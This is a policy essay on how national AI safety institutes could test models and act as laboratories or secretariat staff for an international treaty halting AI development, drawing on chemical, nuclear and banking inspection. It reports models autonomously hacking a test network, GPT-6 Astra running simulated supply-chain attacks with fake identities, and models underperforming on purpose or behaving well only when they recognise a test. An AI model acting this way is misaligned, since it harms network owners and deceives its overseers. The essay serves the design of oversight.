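GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and a technical fault cut short a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 in model usage, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both successful models formed hypotheses about the network, ran experiments to test them and built their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its ranges before.

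In April the institute had reported the first success on an easier range, a small and weakly defended network. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* reports the institute's estimate that the 32-step attack would take a person about 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed it in three of ten attempts. Seven months later, GPT-6.2 Astra was succeeding on a much harder network in every attempt.

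The test has limits, and the institute was open about them:

- OpenAI's safeguards against hacking were switched off, so the results don't describe the public version.
- Nobody was defending the network while the models attacked it.
- The network was small, had no cloud services or real users, and ran without one of Windows' main protections for passwords.
- A mistake in the router's settings let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones.

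The router mistake matters most because the test shows less about getting into a network than about taking it over from inside. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the next version will test the two separately. The result is still strong evidence that the models can defeat good defences without human help. With 12 successes in 12 runs, the true success rate on this network is unlikely to be below about 78%.

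The institute says the result supports the "Critical" cyber rating that OpenAI gave both models. One of OpenAI's criteria for that rating is that a model can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. A government body has thus checked a company's rating against a written criterion, as it might have to under a treaty limiting capabilities.

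A dozen runs cost only around $2,000 at the median price. The institute's main expense was designing, building and securing the range, which took five months. The models beat it the first time it was used. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, had expected it to remain unbeaten "for a lot longer" (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). Even the experts who know these models best misjudge how fast they improve, so a treaty that asked them to predict when AI would become too dangerous would have the same problem.

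### Why a failed test proves little

A test can prove that a model is able to carry out an attack, but a failed attempt doesn't rule out that ability. The institute calls its results for GPT-5.6 Sol "a floor, not a ceiling" and says the model might have succeeded with more time, more computing power or different prompts.

Part of the problem is that a capable model can fail every test run by chance, and evaluators can calculate how likely this is. If a model succeeds in a fraction p of its runs, the probability that n runs all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. If Mythos Preview's true success rate on the easier range was 30%, a laboratory that tried it only three times would have had about a one in three chance (0.7³) of seeing only failures. After 12 straight failures, evaluators could say with 95% confidence only that the true rate was below about 22%. To say with the same confidence that it was below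 1%, they would need about 300 straight failures, which would cost at least $50,000 at GPT-6.2 Astra's price per run. An attacker with a 1% chance of success per run could also try 300 times, and would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

Repeating a test doesn't help if every run uses the same bad prompt. A user may later find a better prompt, add tools or guide the model by hand. The institute did not measure how much the models it tested could help a human attacker. A model that recognises a test might also perform badly on purpose.

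Testers can reduce the problem by leaving a margin. If a model fails an easy attack even with expert help and generous resources, it will probably fail a much harder one. However, testers can't easily predict how long a margin will last. Between April and November, the margin between a weakly defended network and a hardened one disappeared. Margins should last longer under a working halt because models would change more slowly, which would make capability evaluations more reliable than they are now.

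As the objection says, evaluations can't certify a model as harmless. That is a good reason to keep a limit on training compute and to use evaluations mainly to make the rules stricter. A treaty could allow the compute limit to be lowered immediately after a worrying test result, but require more evidence than a reassuring result before it is raised.

### Budgets and staff

ABC News reported in November that the American centre, CAISSI, gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the UK institute's budget. It has no permanent head. The government hired and fired a director within days in April, the replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been standing in. The centre has stopped publishing its reports on the safety of particular models, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

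The UK's AI Security Institute is in a far better position. It has more than 100 technical staff, and its leaders include people who came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised it an additional £120 million in October. The same package pays for a separate AI Biosecurity Lab, to which OpenAI and Anthropic will contribute up to £200 million in free use of their models. This support would create a conflict of interest if the lab had to help enforce a halt against those two companies.

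The figures for other countries are older. Many come from announcements and plans from 2024 and 2025, and some cover more than the institute itself.

| Body | Money and staff |
|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | About $80 million a year before the new £120 million; more than 100 technical staff |
| CAISSI (US) | $10 million a year; about 30 staff in mid-2026 |
| European Commission's AI Office | More than 125 staff in 2025, many of whom work on policy or on promoting AI |
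| Canada | C$50 million over five years |
| Singapore | S$50 million for the university research centre that became the institute |
| Japan | Around 30 staff in late 2025, with plans for about 200 |
| South Korea | About 30 staff planned for 2025 |
| India | About 205 million rupees ($2.4 million) over five years for the whole "safe and trusted AI" part of the national AI programme |
| France | No new organisation; four existing public bodies share the work |

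Only the British institute and the European AI Office are large enough to take on a second major job. Keeping one person on duty day and night takes about five employees, since a week has 168 hours and each of them works about 35. If CAISSI had to monitor data centres, its 30 staff could fill six round-the-clock posts, and nobody would be left to test models. Its yearly budget would buy about 320 H100s at 2025 prices, with nothing left for electricity or salaries, so it could hardly build the trusted data centre that inspectors need to repeat declared work.

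More money would help, but the institutes would have to use it to hire customs investigators rather than more specialists in jailbreaks. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four of the UK institute's experts trying to trick a chatbot into explaining how to make anthrax as a weapon. People who are good at this are scarce, and a government would waste their skills by sending them to count chips.

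### Where a halt would need evaluators

**Updating the limits.** If algorithms keep improving at MIRI's estimated rate of threefold a year, a limit of 10²⁴ operations would have to fall to about 3.7 × 10²² after three years to hold capability steady. If the true rate were fivefold, the limit would have to fall to 8 × 10²¹, and a treaty that assumed threefold would have a limit more than four times too high by then.

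Somebody therefore has to measure the rate, and an institute could do so by running a fixed set of tests on the strongest newly trained models that the treaty allows and recording how much training compute each one used. If models trained with the same amount of compute score higher every year, the limit is too loose. The UK's AI Security Institute already does something similar when it compares open-weight models, which anyone can download, with the most advanced ones. It found that open-weight models had lagged by 6 to 10 months in its 2025 tests and that the gap had since narrowed, although this finding predates the large jumps in cyber ability during 2026.

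The existing models that companies could keep running under the MIRI agreement, which would now include GPT-6.2 Astra, would also need retesting. Better tools and instructions can make a model more dangerous without further training, so this could happen without breaching any compute limit.

**Deciding which narrow systems to allow.** A treaty would probably exempt narrow systems, such as AI that forecasts the weather or reads medical scans, because few governments would want to give them up. Weather models are easy to classify because they take in measurements and produce forecasts. A language model trained for chemistry or programming is harder to classify because it may also have learned general skills. Evaluators could give it tasks outside its declared field, then measure how much extra training it needs to become good at them.

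Narrow systems can also be dangerous. A model that can only design proteins may still help someone make a pathogen more harmful. The exemption should therefore depend on tests for both specific dangers and general ability, and institutes with biologists and cyber specialists are well placed to run them.

**Judging when to lift the halt** would be the evaluators' hardest job. Ideally, Scher and Thiergart would have states approve dangerous AI projects on the basis of a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe in its intended use. They chose compute limits instead because AI safety is not yet understood well enough for that.

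Today, developers can often argue that a model is safe because it isn't capable of serious harm. They couldn't argue that about superintelligence, so they would have to show either that the system wouldn't do harm or that people could stop it if it tried. Tests of dangerous abilities would contribute little to either argument.

Institutes have begun to test what models tend to do. In September the UK institute reported that GPT-6 Astra attacked simulated open-source software projects in 29.2% of its simulations (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*). The model created fake identities and submitted malicious code.

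A result like that is a clear reason to keep a halt in place, but nobody knows what result would justify ending one. A system that did nothing harmful in 300 simulations could still act harmfully once in every 100 uses, and a system that could recognise the simulations could behave well in all of them. Researchers would have to understand why a system behaves as it does, and the institutes could spend the years of a halt working on that.

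## How national institutes could serve as laboratories for an inspectorate

An institute could take part in a halt without having any power over companies. International inspectors would collect evidence, such as a copy of a model or the logs of a training run, and send it to institutes in several countries. Each institute would analyse the evidence separately and report to the inspectorate, which would decide what to do. The right to see the evidence would come from the treaty, so even the British institute, which has no statutory basis, could do this work.

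Chemical weapons inspectors have long used national laboratories in this way, including some in countries that deeply distrust each other.

### How a chemical laboratory qualifies

In March 2026, the OPCW's list of laboratories for analysing environmental samples, such as soil and water, had 29 laboratories in 24 countries (OPCW, *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples*, 2026). China, Russia and the United States each had two, and Britain, Iran and Pakistan each had one. A second list, for biomedical samples such as blood, had 18 laboratories in 14 countries in August 2024 (OPCW, 2024).

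To get on the environmental list, a laboratory needs accreditation for its quality system. It must also have entered at least three of the OPCW's last five proficiency tests, and its last three grades must be three A's or two A's and a B. It then has to take a test every calendar year, with some exceptions. If its grades fall, the OPCW can suspend it or remove it from the list, and it gets no more real samples until it qualifies again. Four of the 29 laboratories on the list were under suspension in March. They are probably the ones in Japan, Poland and Romania and one of India's two, because no others on the list had a C or D in the last six rounds.

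The 58th test ran from October 2025 to March 2026, and OPCW (2026) describes how it worked. A South Korean military laboratory prepared samples containing seven chemicals that the participants had to identify. Thirty laboratories analysed them, five of which were only practising and got no grade. A Spanish laboratory evaluated the reports. The other 25 did as follows:

| Grade | Result | Laboratories |
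|---|---|---|
| A | All seven chemicals, with enough data to prove each | 12 |
| B | Six of the seven | 8 |
| C | More found than missed | 3 |
| D | Fewer than half | 2 |

Hungary's military laboratory named all seven chemicals but still got a D because it had not supplied enough data for any of them. This strictness is useful between rivals because it lets other chemists check a laboratory's answer rather than just decide whether to believe it.

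False positives bring an even worse grade. Atas explains in a presentation on Turkey's designated laboratory that reporting a chemical that isn't there means failing the whole test. Without this rule, a laboratory could find all seven chemicals by naming hundreds. Participants have 15 days to analyse six samples and write their reports, and reference databases often lack one or two of the chemicals.

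After the test, the participants discuss the preliminary evaluation with the secretariat and have two weeks to comment. A laboratory that made a mistake must explain the cause and what it has done about it before it can enter the next test. The organising jobs also move from country to country, so another country's military chemists may set a laboratory's next test. In the 56th test, a British laboratory prepared the samples and a Brazilian one evaluated the results, according to OPCW (2025). In the 58th, all six laboratories from China, Russia, Iran and the United States got an A.

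### From a sample to a finding

When inspectors take a real sample, they seal it and record everyone who handles it. OPCW's *Designated Laboratories* lists keeping this record, called the chain of custody, among the skills that the proficiency tests cover. If a sample leaves the site, the convention requires at least two designated laboratories to analyse it. The inspected state may keep a portion for its own chemists. The laboratories sign confidentiality agreements, and the OPCW doesn't tell the public which ones it used.

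Each laboratory receives three containers without knowing which is which. They hold the real sample, a control sample and a blank, according to *Sample Proficiency Test exercise*, from LLNL, an American designated laboratory. The control and the blank help when two laboratories disagree. If one laboratory missed a known chemical in the control, its failure to find anything in the real sample means little. If it found something in the blank, its equipment was probably contaminated. If both laboratories got the control and the blank right, the secretariat can compare their raw data and send a reserve portion to a third laboratory. The convention has no rule for settling the disagreement by a vote.

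In 2018, designated laboratories confirmed Britain's identification of the nerve agent that had poisoned a former Russian spy in Salisbury. Russia's foreign minister then announced that the Swiss laboratory had also found traces of a different substance, BZ. The OPCW replied that its own staff had put a BZ precursor into the control sample, so the Swiss chemists had found what they should have. Russia still rejected the conclusion. Agreement between laboratories can persuade undecided governments, but an accused government may have reasons to reject any result.

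### Nuclear laboratories and monitoring stations

The IAEA has a laboratory near Vienna, but it still depends on national ones. *The IAEA Network of Analytical Laboratories (NWAL) and the Need to Expand*, an older conference paper, reports that the Vienna laboratory could analyse no more than 20% of the environmental samples. The network then had twenty-five laboratories from twelve states and the European Commission. Over a decade, the number of samples had doubled from about 300 to 600 a year, while the number of laboratories had hardly grown. A halt inspectorate would face the same shortage if it relied on a few institutes.

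A laboratory does not have to qualify in every area of the work. SRNL's *Network of Analytical Laboratories* lists five, including preparing reference materials for checking other laboratories' measurements. A small AI institute could likewise specialise in building test models and leave the most expensive evaluations to others.

Britain contributes two laboratories, one of them at Aldermaston, where it makes its nuclear warheads. According to UKNNL (2026), which administers the British contribution, Britain delivered more than 35 tasks worth over £5 million in total between 2021 and 2024, or very roughly £140,000 each. A government can evidently let scientists at a nuclear weapons site work for an international inspectorate at modest cost.

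The treaty banning nuclear tests goes further in sharing out the measurement work. It plans for 321 monitoring stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries. The stations monitor the ground, sea and air for shock waves, or sample the air for radioactive particles. Host countries run most of them to common technical standards and send the data to Vienna, where every signatory can access it. Although the treaty has never entered into force, the stations detected all six of North Korea's announced tests.

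If a country falsified data from a seismic station it hosts, the data would conflict with readings from neighbouring countries, because an explosion shakes the ground far beyond the border. A training run sends out no such signal, so stations in other countries couldn't check the readings from a meter that the host runs in a data centre. For finished models, an inspectorate could create a similar check by giving the same model to several institutes and comparing their results.

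### A proficiency test for AI

Suppose the organiser makes three versions of a small model that anyone can download. The organiser trains the first until it can break into an invented database program in 60% of attempts, but it uses this skill only when the prompt contains a password. The second gets the same amount of harmless training, and the third stays as it was. Ryan Greenblatt, Fabien Roger and others built similar password-locked models in 2024. They found that a little further training on good examples often brought out the hidden ability without the password.

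Each institute receives the three files under code numbers, without the password. It has 15 days to work out which model has been trained to attack something and to measure how often the attack works. To estimate a success rate of 60% to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence, it needs about

1.96² × 0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 0.1² ≈ 92 runs.

The institute also submits its prompts, settings and logs so that another institute can repeat the attack. A correct answer without this material would earn no marks, as with the Hungarian chemists. The model is of no use to a spy, so the organiser could send it to Washington and Beijing on the same day.

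The organiser knows which abilities it planted but can't list everything else the model can do, so if an institute reports an unexpected ability, the examiners would have to repeat the test before calling it a false alarm. A planted ability in a small model may also be much easier to find than a natural one in a large model, so a good grade would be weaker evidence than it is in chemistry.

For a treaty that limits training compute, institutes would also need to pass a test on training logs. The organiser could carry out ten small training runs and falsify some of the logs. It might record a crash and a restart, as in the data centre example above, when the engineers had really trained a second model. The institutes would have to find the false logs without accusing the owners of genuine ones.

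Fifteen days would be too slow for a live case. The 20,000-chip site would have to stay idle throughout, losing 7.2 million chip-hours worth about $14 million at a rental price of $2 each. Institutes would need a shorter deadline for a first answer, perhaps two or three days.

### What the Network has tried

The Network's members have run four joint testing exercises since 2024, without grades or hidden contents. No Chinese body took part in any of them, although the third included tasks in Mandarin.

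| Exercise | Participants | What they tested |
|---|---|---|
| October–November 2024 | US, UK and Singapore | One model's arithmetic, reading and languages |
| Published February 2025 | Singapore, Japan and the UK led; Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea joined | How well models follow safety rules in different languages |
| Published January 2026 | The same nine | AI agents: data leaks, fraud and cyber-attacks |
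| Published June 2026 | Singapore and South Korea | Data leaks by agents in 12 routine tasks |

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports the results of the first exercise. All three institutes gave the same school mathematics questions to Llama-3.1 405B, a model that anyone can download. Singapore measured 89.9% correct answers, while the other two got about 95% and 96%. The institutes exchanged code and logs and found that the results differed because their software extracted the final answer in different ways and they allowed the model different lengths for its reasoning. After corrections, Singapore's figure rose to 96.2%.

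On a reading test, the American institute measured a score of 82.7 for the model, compared with 77.5 in Singapore and 73.3 in Britain. The scores differed because the American institute chose to spend extra time improving its instructions and asked the model to reason step by step. If a treaty had banned models that scored above 80, two of the three institutes would have cleared this model.

*Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) describes the second exercise, which was meant to develop a shared way of testing models across many languages. The third tested agents, which use tools and act by themselves. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report in *International Joint Testing Exercise* that two models behaved safely in only 46% and 23% of the tasks on average. Two other AI models also judged the results, and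 they disagreed with the human judges in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the judge and the language. Humans also disagreed with each other, for instance on whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without anonymising it. A treaty organisation would have to settle such questions before grading anyone.

In the cyber part, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office tested two models on 119 hacking tasks, partly with software that the American centre had written. Many failures had little to do with the models' abilities. One task gave a file's name as "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", which alone spoiled four of ten attempts. A search of the logs linked 40% of one model's failures and 13% of the other's to faults in the test environment. Chemists use blanks and controls to catch this kind of error. Without similar checks, an inspectorate using faulty tests could declare a dangerous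 model safe.

The Singapore AI Safety Institute and Korea AI Safety Institute (2026) agreed on the main features of the agent beforehand for the fourth exercise.

Members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science put some of these lessons into its July 2026 guidance document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. It recommends that evaluators always score answers the same way, but lets them vary their prompts when they want to find a model's best performance. In that case, it recommends that they improve the prompts on one set of questions, typically 70–80% of the total, and keep the rest unseen until the final measurement.

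The guidance is useful for a new testing company but covers little of what a halt inspectorate would need. It leaves out tests of agents, attempts to get round safeguards, studies of how much a model helps a person do harm, and how to interpret results. Members may cover these later.

### When several institutes must agree

Governments that distrust each other's institutes might still trust a result that several institutes reach independently. How well this works depends on what the institutes have to agree on.

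If each of three institutes has a 20% chance of missing a dangerous ability through an honest mistake, and their mistakes are independent, all three will miss it in only 0.2³ = 0.8% of cases. But if they use the same prompts and software, they may make the same mistake, and the chance that all three miss it could stay near 20%. Common methods make results easier to compare but also make shared errors more likely. The Network's distinction between scoring and prompting would therefore suit a treaty too. Institutes should all score results the same way but use their own methods to look for abilities.

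Dishonest institutes are a different problem. Suppose the inspectorate picks three institutes at random from ten, and three of the ten would lie to protect the country whose model is under test. The chance that the liars can block a true finding depends heavily on the voting rule:

| Rule for finding a violation | Liars needed to block it | Chance that they can |
|---|---|---|
| All three institutes must report it | 1 | 71% |
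| Two of the three must report it | 2 | 18% |
| One report is enough, if others can repeat it | 3 | 0.8% |

Requiring every institute to agree is the worst choice, although it sounds the most cautious. In the reading test, even a majority vote among honest institutes would have given the wrong answer, because the American team had tried harder than the others. An inspectorate should use the highest score that a second team can reproduce from the first team's instructions.

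Under that rule, a Chinese institute that broke through an American model's safeguards would have to show how it did so. American staff could repeat the steps in front of the inspectors, which would expose a false accusation. Rivals therefore wouldn't have to trust each other's claims about the abilities they find.

Negative results would still require some trust, because failing to find something proves little. A negative result is most convincing from an institute that wanted to find something, so the testers should always include one from a rival of the country that built the model. At present that is impossible for American models if the rival is China. Beijing probably sees the Network's ten members as largely the United States and its friends, so their agreement would persuade it little more than one American report would. China has bodies that do similar work, and its chemists already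 take the OPCW's tests alongside American chemists, so the obstacle seems more political than technical.

### Institutes that hold back

An institute might join the tests but keep its best methods to itself. A team that knows an unusually good way to make a model attack computer networks may prefer to save it for its own country's intelligence service. Even open institutes have good reasons to keep some methods secret. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the Canadian contribution to the Network's discussions, proposes sharing techniques that help attackers only with trusted parties, such as the Network's members, which do not include China.

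Proficiency tests can set a minimum standard for an institute's methods, because an institute that fails to find the planted abilities loses its designation. It can still keep better methods in reserve. It could also work hard in the tests and carelessly in real cases. The inspectorate could discourage this by mixing models with planted abilities into the real work, as the OPCW does with control samples. The disguise would be imperfect, because experienced testers can often recognise a well-known model from its style.

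### Sending a model to a rival

Model weights are a more serious difficulty. Chemists use up part of a soil sample when they analyse it, and the rest has no commercial value, whereas a laboratory could copy a model's weights perfectly without anyone noticing. A model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a cheap portable drive. If the model is good at hacking, the testers would also be receiving a weapon. Any American government is unlikely to let inspectors send such a file to Beijing, and China would presumably refuse to let them send one to the United States.

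The testers could travel to the model instead. Inspectors would need a trusted data centre, which Baker and colleagues call a "trusted cluster", to repeat declared work, and it could also host these tests. Staff from each institute would bring their tests, run them there and leave with only the agreed results. The computers would have to protect the tests as well as the weights, because a developer who saw the questions could train its next model on them. The Canadian authors think evaluators have to withhold much of their test sets for this reason.

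Inspectors would also need a chain of custody for files. When they copy the weights, they can calculate a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one number in the file. Each institute repeats the calculation before it starts work, and a matching code shows that it has the same file as the others. The hash would not reveal whether the developer had handed over a weaker model, so inspectors should either copy the weights directly from the machines during training, or restart the training from a saved version and check whether it produces the model they were given.

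The Network's guidance covers only accidental versions of this problem. Technical faults can make a model perform worse than it should, so evaluators should check whether their scores roughly match the developer's published scores. An inspectorate couldn't rely on this check, because the developer might be hiding something.

None of these secrets would hinder a first graded round that used open-weight models, since every government can already download those models. The main drawbacks would be the computer time needed and the risk of embarrassment if a well-known institute got a D.

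## How institutes could be absorbed into an international secretariat

A designated laboratory remains part of its own government. Governments could also move some of their institutes' people or work into the treaty's secretariat, which in the MIRI agreement would be the Coalition Technical Body. They could keep their institutes and lend staff to the secretariat, form mixed teams under an international official, or give the whole job to a body that several countries share. Arms inspectors, bank supervisors and nuclear agencies have long experience with these arrangements.

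### Lending and recruiting staff

After the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council set up a special commission, UNSCOM, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its long-range missiles. Governments lent it most of its staff and kept paying them, according to the UN (2000). An interviewee told a UN oral history project that Germany also provided helicopter support, France protective suits and Britain computers. Borrowing staff and equipment was quick, and UNSCOM began its first inspection about two months after the Council's vote.

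It also gave governments access to the inspections. Early in 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the inspectors' work to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. Iraq had long accused the inspectors of spying, and the reports gave it some evidence. At the end of that year, the Council replaced UNSCOM with a new commission, UNMOVIC, whose staff were UN employees. A British minister told the UK Parliament that UNMOVIC recruited directly and did not have to tell the British government which Britons it hired. As far as the government knew, seven worked there full time.

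Under its statute, the IAEA recruits staff first for competence and then for a wide geographical spread. Governments also lend it experts free of charge through 24 support programmes, which the IAEA's *Member States Support Programmes* describes. Sixteen states, including the United States, China and Russia, have agreements to pay for junior officers in its secretariat. A halt secretariat could sensibly likewise hire the inspectors who enter other countries' data centres and borrow specialists for particular tests.

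Hiring depends on a steady budget. The IAEA's *Staffing of the Agency's Secretariat* (2025) reports 199 vacancies among 1,335 regular professional posts in June 2025, or 15%. The agency received an average of 142 applications per post but delayed some appointments for lack of money. Over two years, 249 staff left and 175 joined.

The institutes don't have many people to lend. If the British, American, Japanese and South Korean institutes and the European AI Office each lent a tenth of their staff, the secretariat would get about 30 people. That would make a good evaluation team but a very small inspectorate.

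### Joint teams under international direction

Until November 2014 each euro-area country supervised its own banks. National supervisors consulted each other, but the EU concluded from the financial crisis that "mere coordination is not enough". The European Central Bank (ECB) then took over supervising the most important banks, under a system called the Single Supervisory Mechanism.

A bank counts as significant if it has assets of at least €30 billion or 20% of its country's yearly output, or is one of the country's three largest, according to the Bundesbank's *Cooperation in the Single Supervisory Mechanism*. The ECB's *Single Supervisory Mechanism* reports that there were 111 such banks in March 2023, which held almost 82% of banking assets. National supervisors kept supervising the others, which numbered about 3,500 when the system began. CMS Law-Now's *ECB is now one of the leading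 global bank regulators* adds that the ECB can give instructions about these smaller banks and can take over supervising any of them.

The ECB's *Joint Supervisory Teams* describes the joint team that supervises each significant bank. A coordinator at the ECB, generally from a different country than the bank, leads the team for three to five years. National supervisors supply sub-coordinators, each responsible for a subject or a region, and experts from the ECB and the national supervisors do the rest of the work. A large German bank with a Spanish subsidiary might have an Italian coordinator, a German sub-coordinator for its lending and a Spanish one for the subsidiary. The team reviews the bank's risks, proposes a programme of inspections and carries it out.

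The team can only propose binding decisions to the ECB's supervisory board, where national supervisors hold most of the votes. The board's draft decision takes effect unless the ECB's Governing Council objects, normally within ten working days. The bank's home supervisor has one vote among more than twenty, so it can't protect the bank alone.

A halt treaty could give each large AI developer a similar team. For an American company, the coordinator might be Japanese, with a sub-coordinator from CAISSI and experts from the British institute and a Chinese laboratory. Joint teams could also supervise every data centre with more than, say, 10,000 chips, as well as the three largest in each member country, so that no country would be outside the system. National authorities would supervise the smaller sites, but the secretariat could take over supervision of any site where it thought the national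 authority was too lenient.

The decision procedure would have to be much faster. Ten working days is normally two weeks, long enough for the site with 20,000 chips to complete nine training runs at the treaty's limit. The coordinator would need the power to pause a run immediately, and the board could review the order afterwards.

It is harder to see why the United States and China would agree to this. Euro-area governments had a strong financial motive. In June 2012 their leaders decided that the common rescue fund could put money directly into troubled banks once a single supervisor existed. Countries with weak banks hoped for the money, and the countries likely to pay wanted control over how those banks behaved. Even with EU law and a common court already in place, the supervisor took almost two and a half years to start work. The United States and China share no court. Each would gain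 assurance that the other had stopped, which might be enough if both were frightened of superintelligence.

### Regional bodies that take over the work

Euratom, the European nuclear community that six countries founded in 1957, took over most of its members' safeguards work. Nuclear operators report their material directly to the European Commission, and the Commission's own inspectors check the reports. The Commission can also punish companies. In 1990 it put a German fuel factory under outside administration for four months because the factory had broken the safeguards rules. The IAEA deals mainly with the Commission but also makes its own checks.

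Argentina and Brazil chose a lighter arrangement. They were rivals, and both had accelerated their nuclear programmes under military governments. In 1991 they created a joint agency, ABACC, to verify that all their nuclear material stayed in peaceful use. *ABACC to the future* (Dunlap, 2022) describes how each country's experts inspect the other's plants. The inspectors keep their regular jobs and work for ABACC only during missions, so they know the kind of plant they are visiting. The two countries split ABACC's budget of about $5 million a year equally. ABACC can't afford its own laboratories, so an Argentine laboratory may analyse Brazilian samples.

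*Three Decades of ABACC* (Gonzalez, de Araujo et al., 2024) puts ABACC's pool of inspectors at about 50 from each country. In 2023 they carried out about 167 inspections and visits at 76 facilities, which took 874 working days including travel and preparation, or about nine days per inspector. By 2025 ABACC had made more than 3,500 inspections, over 350 of them unannounced (Marzo, 2025). Both countries kept their national safeguards authorities, which ABACC checks.

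The IAEA joined the arrangement in 1994 under an agreement with Argentina, Brazil and ABACC. *30 years of ABACC* (Marzo, Maceiras and colleagues, 2021) reports that the two agencies have about forty sets of common procedures for sharing equipment and inspect together where they can. Each agency must still reach its own conclusion. ABACC's governing commission has two Argentine and two Brazilian members, so a serious dispute could split it evenly. According to NTI, the IAEA can still refer a violation to the UN Security Council. The MIRI agreement has no outside inspectorate that could reach its own finding if the United States and China disagreed in the Executive Council.

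An American-Chinese version of ABACC would send CAISSI's staff into Chinese data centres and Chinese specialists into American ones. Audits would need only nine days a year from each person, but constant monitoring would take far more people. Keeping one Chinese inspector on duty around the clock at each of 50 American data centres would require about 250 full-time staff, and the United States would need to supply as many if China had the same number of sites.

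Two ABACC directors told Dunlap that three conditions had made their agency possible: compatible technical systems, political and military confidence, and a willingness to accept strict inspection. Dunlap doubts that the model would suit rivals of whom only one has nuclear weapons, such as the two Koreas. That concern applies less to the United States and China, since both are major AI powers. But American and Chinese evaluators have hardly begun to work together, whereas Argentine and Brazilian engineers started in 1980 and their trust spread to politicians over the next eleven years.

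A regional body is more promising for countries with little expertise. The European AI Office already covers 27 states. A Latin American or African institute could represent its members in the secretariat and train their inspectors.

### What would move, and who would pay

| | Lent or recruited staff | Joint teams | Regional body |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Some specialists, for a few years | Experts who stay on national payrolls | Inspectors, full time or for short missions |
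| Tests | Shared software; members keep secret tests | Members share the tests each team needs | One common set |
| Computing | The secretariat rents or builds its own | National and international machines | A shared data centre |
| Classified threat knowledge | Stays at home, apart from tips | Stays at home, apart from briefings | Mostly stays at home |
| Usual payer | The home government for loans, the treaty budget for recruits | National budgets and fees from supervised companies | The member states |

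The software would be the easiest part to move. A secretariat could install Inspect, the UK institute's open-source testing program, on its first day. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) report in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that several other national institutes already use it.

Institutes would transfer almost no classified knowledge to the secretariat. A good test of whether a model helps with making nerve agents may rely on secret details of how they were made in the past. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) suggests sharing methods for such tests only among institutes whose governments already exchange intelligence. The secretariat could ask a national laboratory to run a classified test and report the result, but other states would have to trust a test they couldn't see.

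An international secretariat could not simply take over the institutes' agreements with developers either. Adan and colleagues think the American and British institutes get access partly because the companies are based there and feel pressure from their governments. They advise against extending such access to the whole Network, since some members have weaker security. The secretariat would therefore need a right of access in the treaty.

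Funding a secretariat is easier than it looks, because a halt treaty could charge a fee on registered chips. The ECB already charges the banks it supervises, and Iraq's oil exports funded UNMOVIC. If ten million H100-class chips were registered, an annual fee of $20 per chip would raise $200 million a year, two and a half times the UK institute's budget before its latest increase. The fee would be less than 0.1% of a chip's price. It would give owners a slight reason to hide chips, but the treaty's limits would give them a stronger one.

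### Could the Network become the secretariat?

The Network seems to have no legal personality, the status that lets a body sign contracts, employ people and own property. Governments didn't create it by treaty. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) identifies its founding document as the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). Adan and colleagues described the Network in 2024 as a gathering of separate bodies rather than an entity itself. The British and American institutes organised its meetings, and their governments paid for them.

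Since then the UK has become the Network's coordinator, but the Network's announcements mention no charter, common budget or permanent staff. So it can't rent a data centre or promise a developer confidentiality in its own name. Its British organisers work for the British government, and no treaty protects them from prosecution in a country whose secrets they handle.

Adan and colleagues proposed a modest secretariat, with permanent places for the best-developed institutes, probably the American and British ones, and one to three places that rotate among other members. They also considered putting it inside a single institute, the OECD or the UN. They wanted to improve technical cooperation and warned against creating an independent centre of power too early. A halt would require a secretariat with independent power from the start. It would also require China's participation, but they suggested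 making China an associate member without a vote. Beijing would be very unlikely to let a body that gave it lower status than other members inspect its data centres.

The Network could still grow as the Basel Committee did. Banking supervisors from several countries set up that committee in 1974, also without a treaty. It now has a small secretariat at the Bank for International Settlements, staffed mainly by people on loan from members. The committee's rules have no legal force, but governments copy them into national law. A similar AI committee could write the testing standards for a halt treaty, but it could not carry out inspections.

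China formally proposed a world AI organisation in July 2025. Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026) sketches how a treaty could set one up, with a pool of computing power and a shared facility for testing frontier models. Evaluators from the institutes could work at the facility. But the plan leaves out military AI and is meant to spread the technology as well as make it safer. It would also start with a general convention and add stricter protocols as states agreed to them, which is too slow for a halt.

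A better way to begin would be to set up a preparatory commission, as states did immediately after signing the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1993. That commission wrote inspection procedures and trained inspectors before the treaty entered into force in 1997. A halt treaty's signatories could do the same in months, borrowing evaluators from the Network's members and from China on equal terms. The new commission would have the legal status to employ these evaluators, and it would use the Network's methods.

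### The case for absorption

Few people can test the most advanced models well, and ten institutes waste much of these people's time if each builds its own cyber range. The UK institute spent five months on its range, Zero Energy. A secretariat could build one range for everyone and hire specialists whom a small country would never need full time. It could also require one scoring method, which would prevent mismatched results like those in the Network's first joint exercise.

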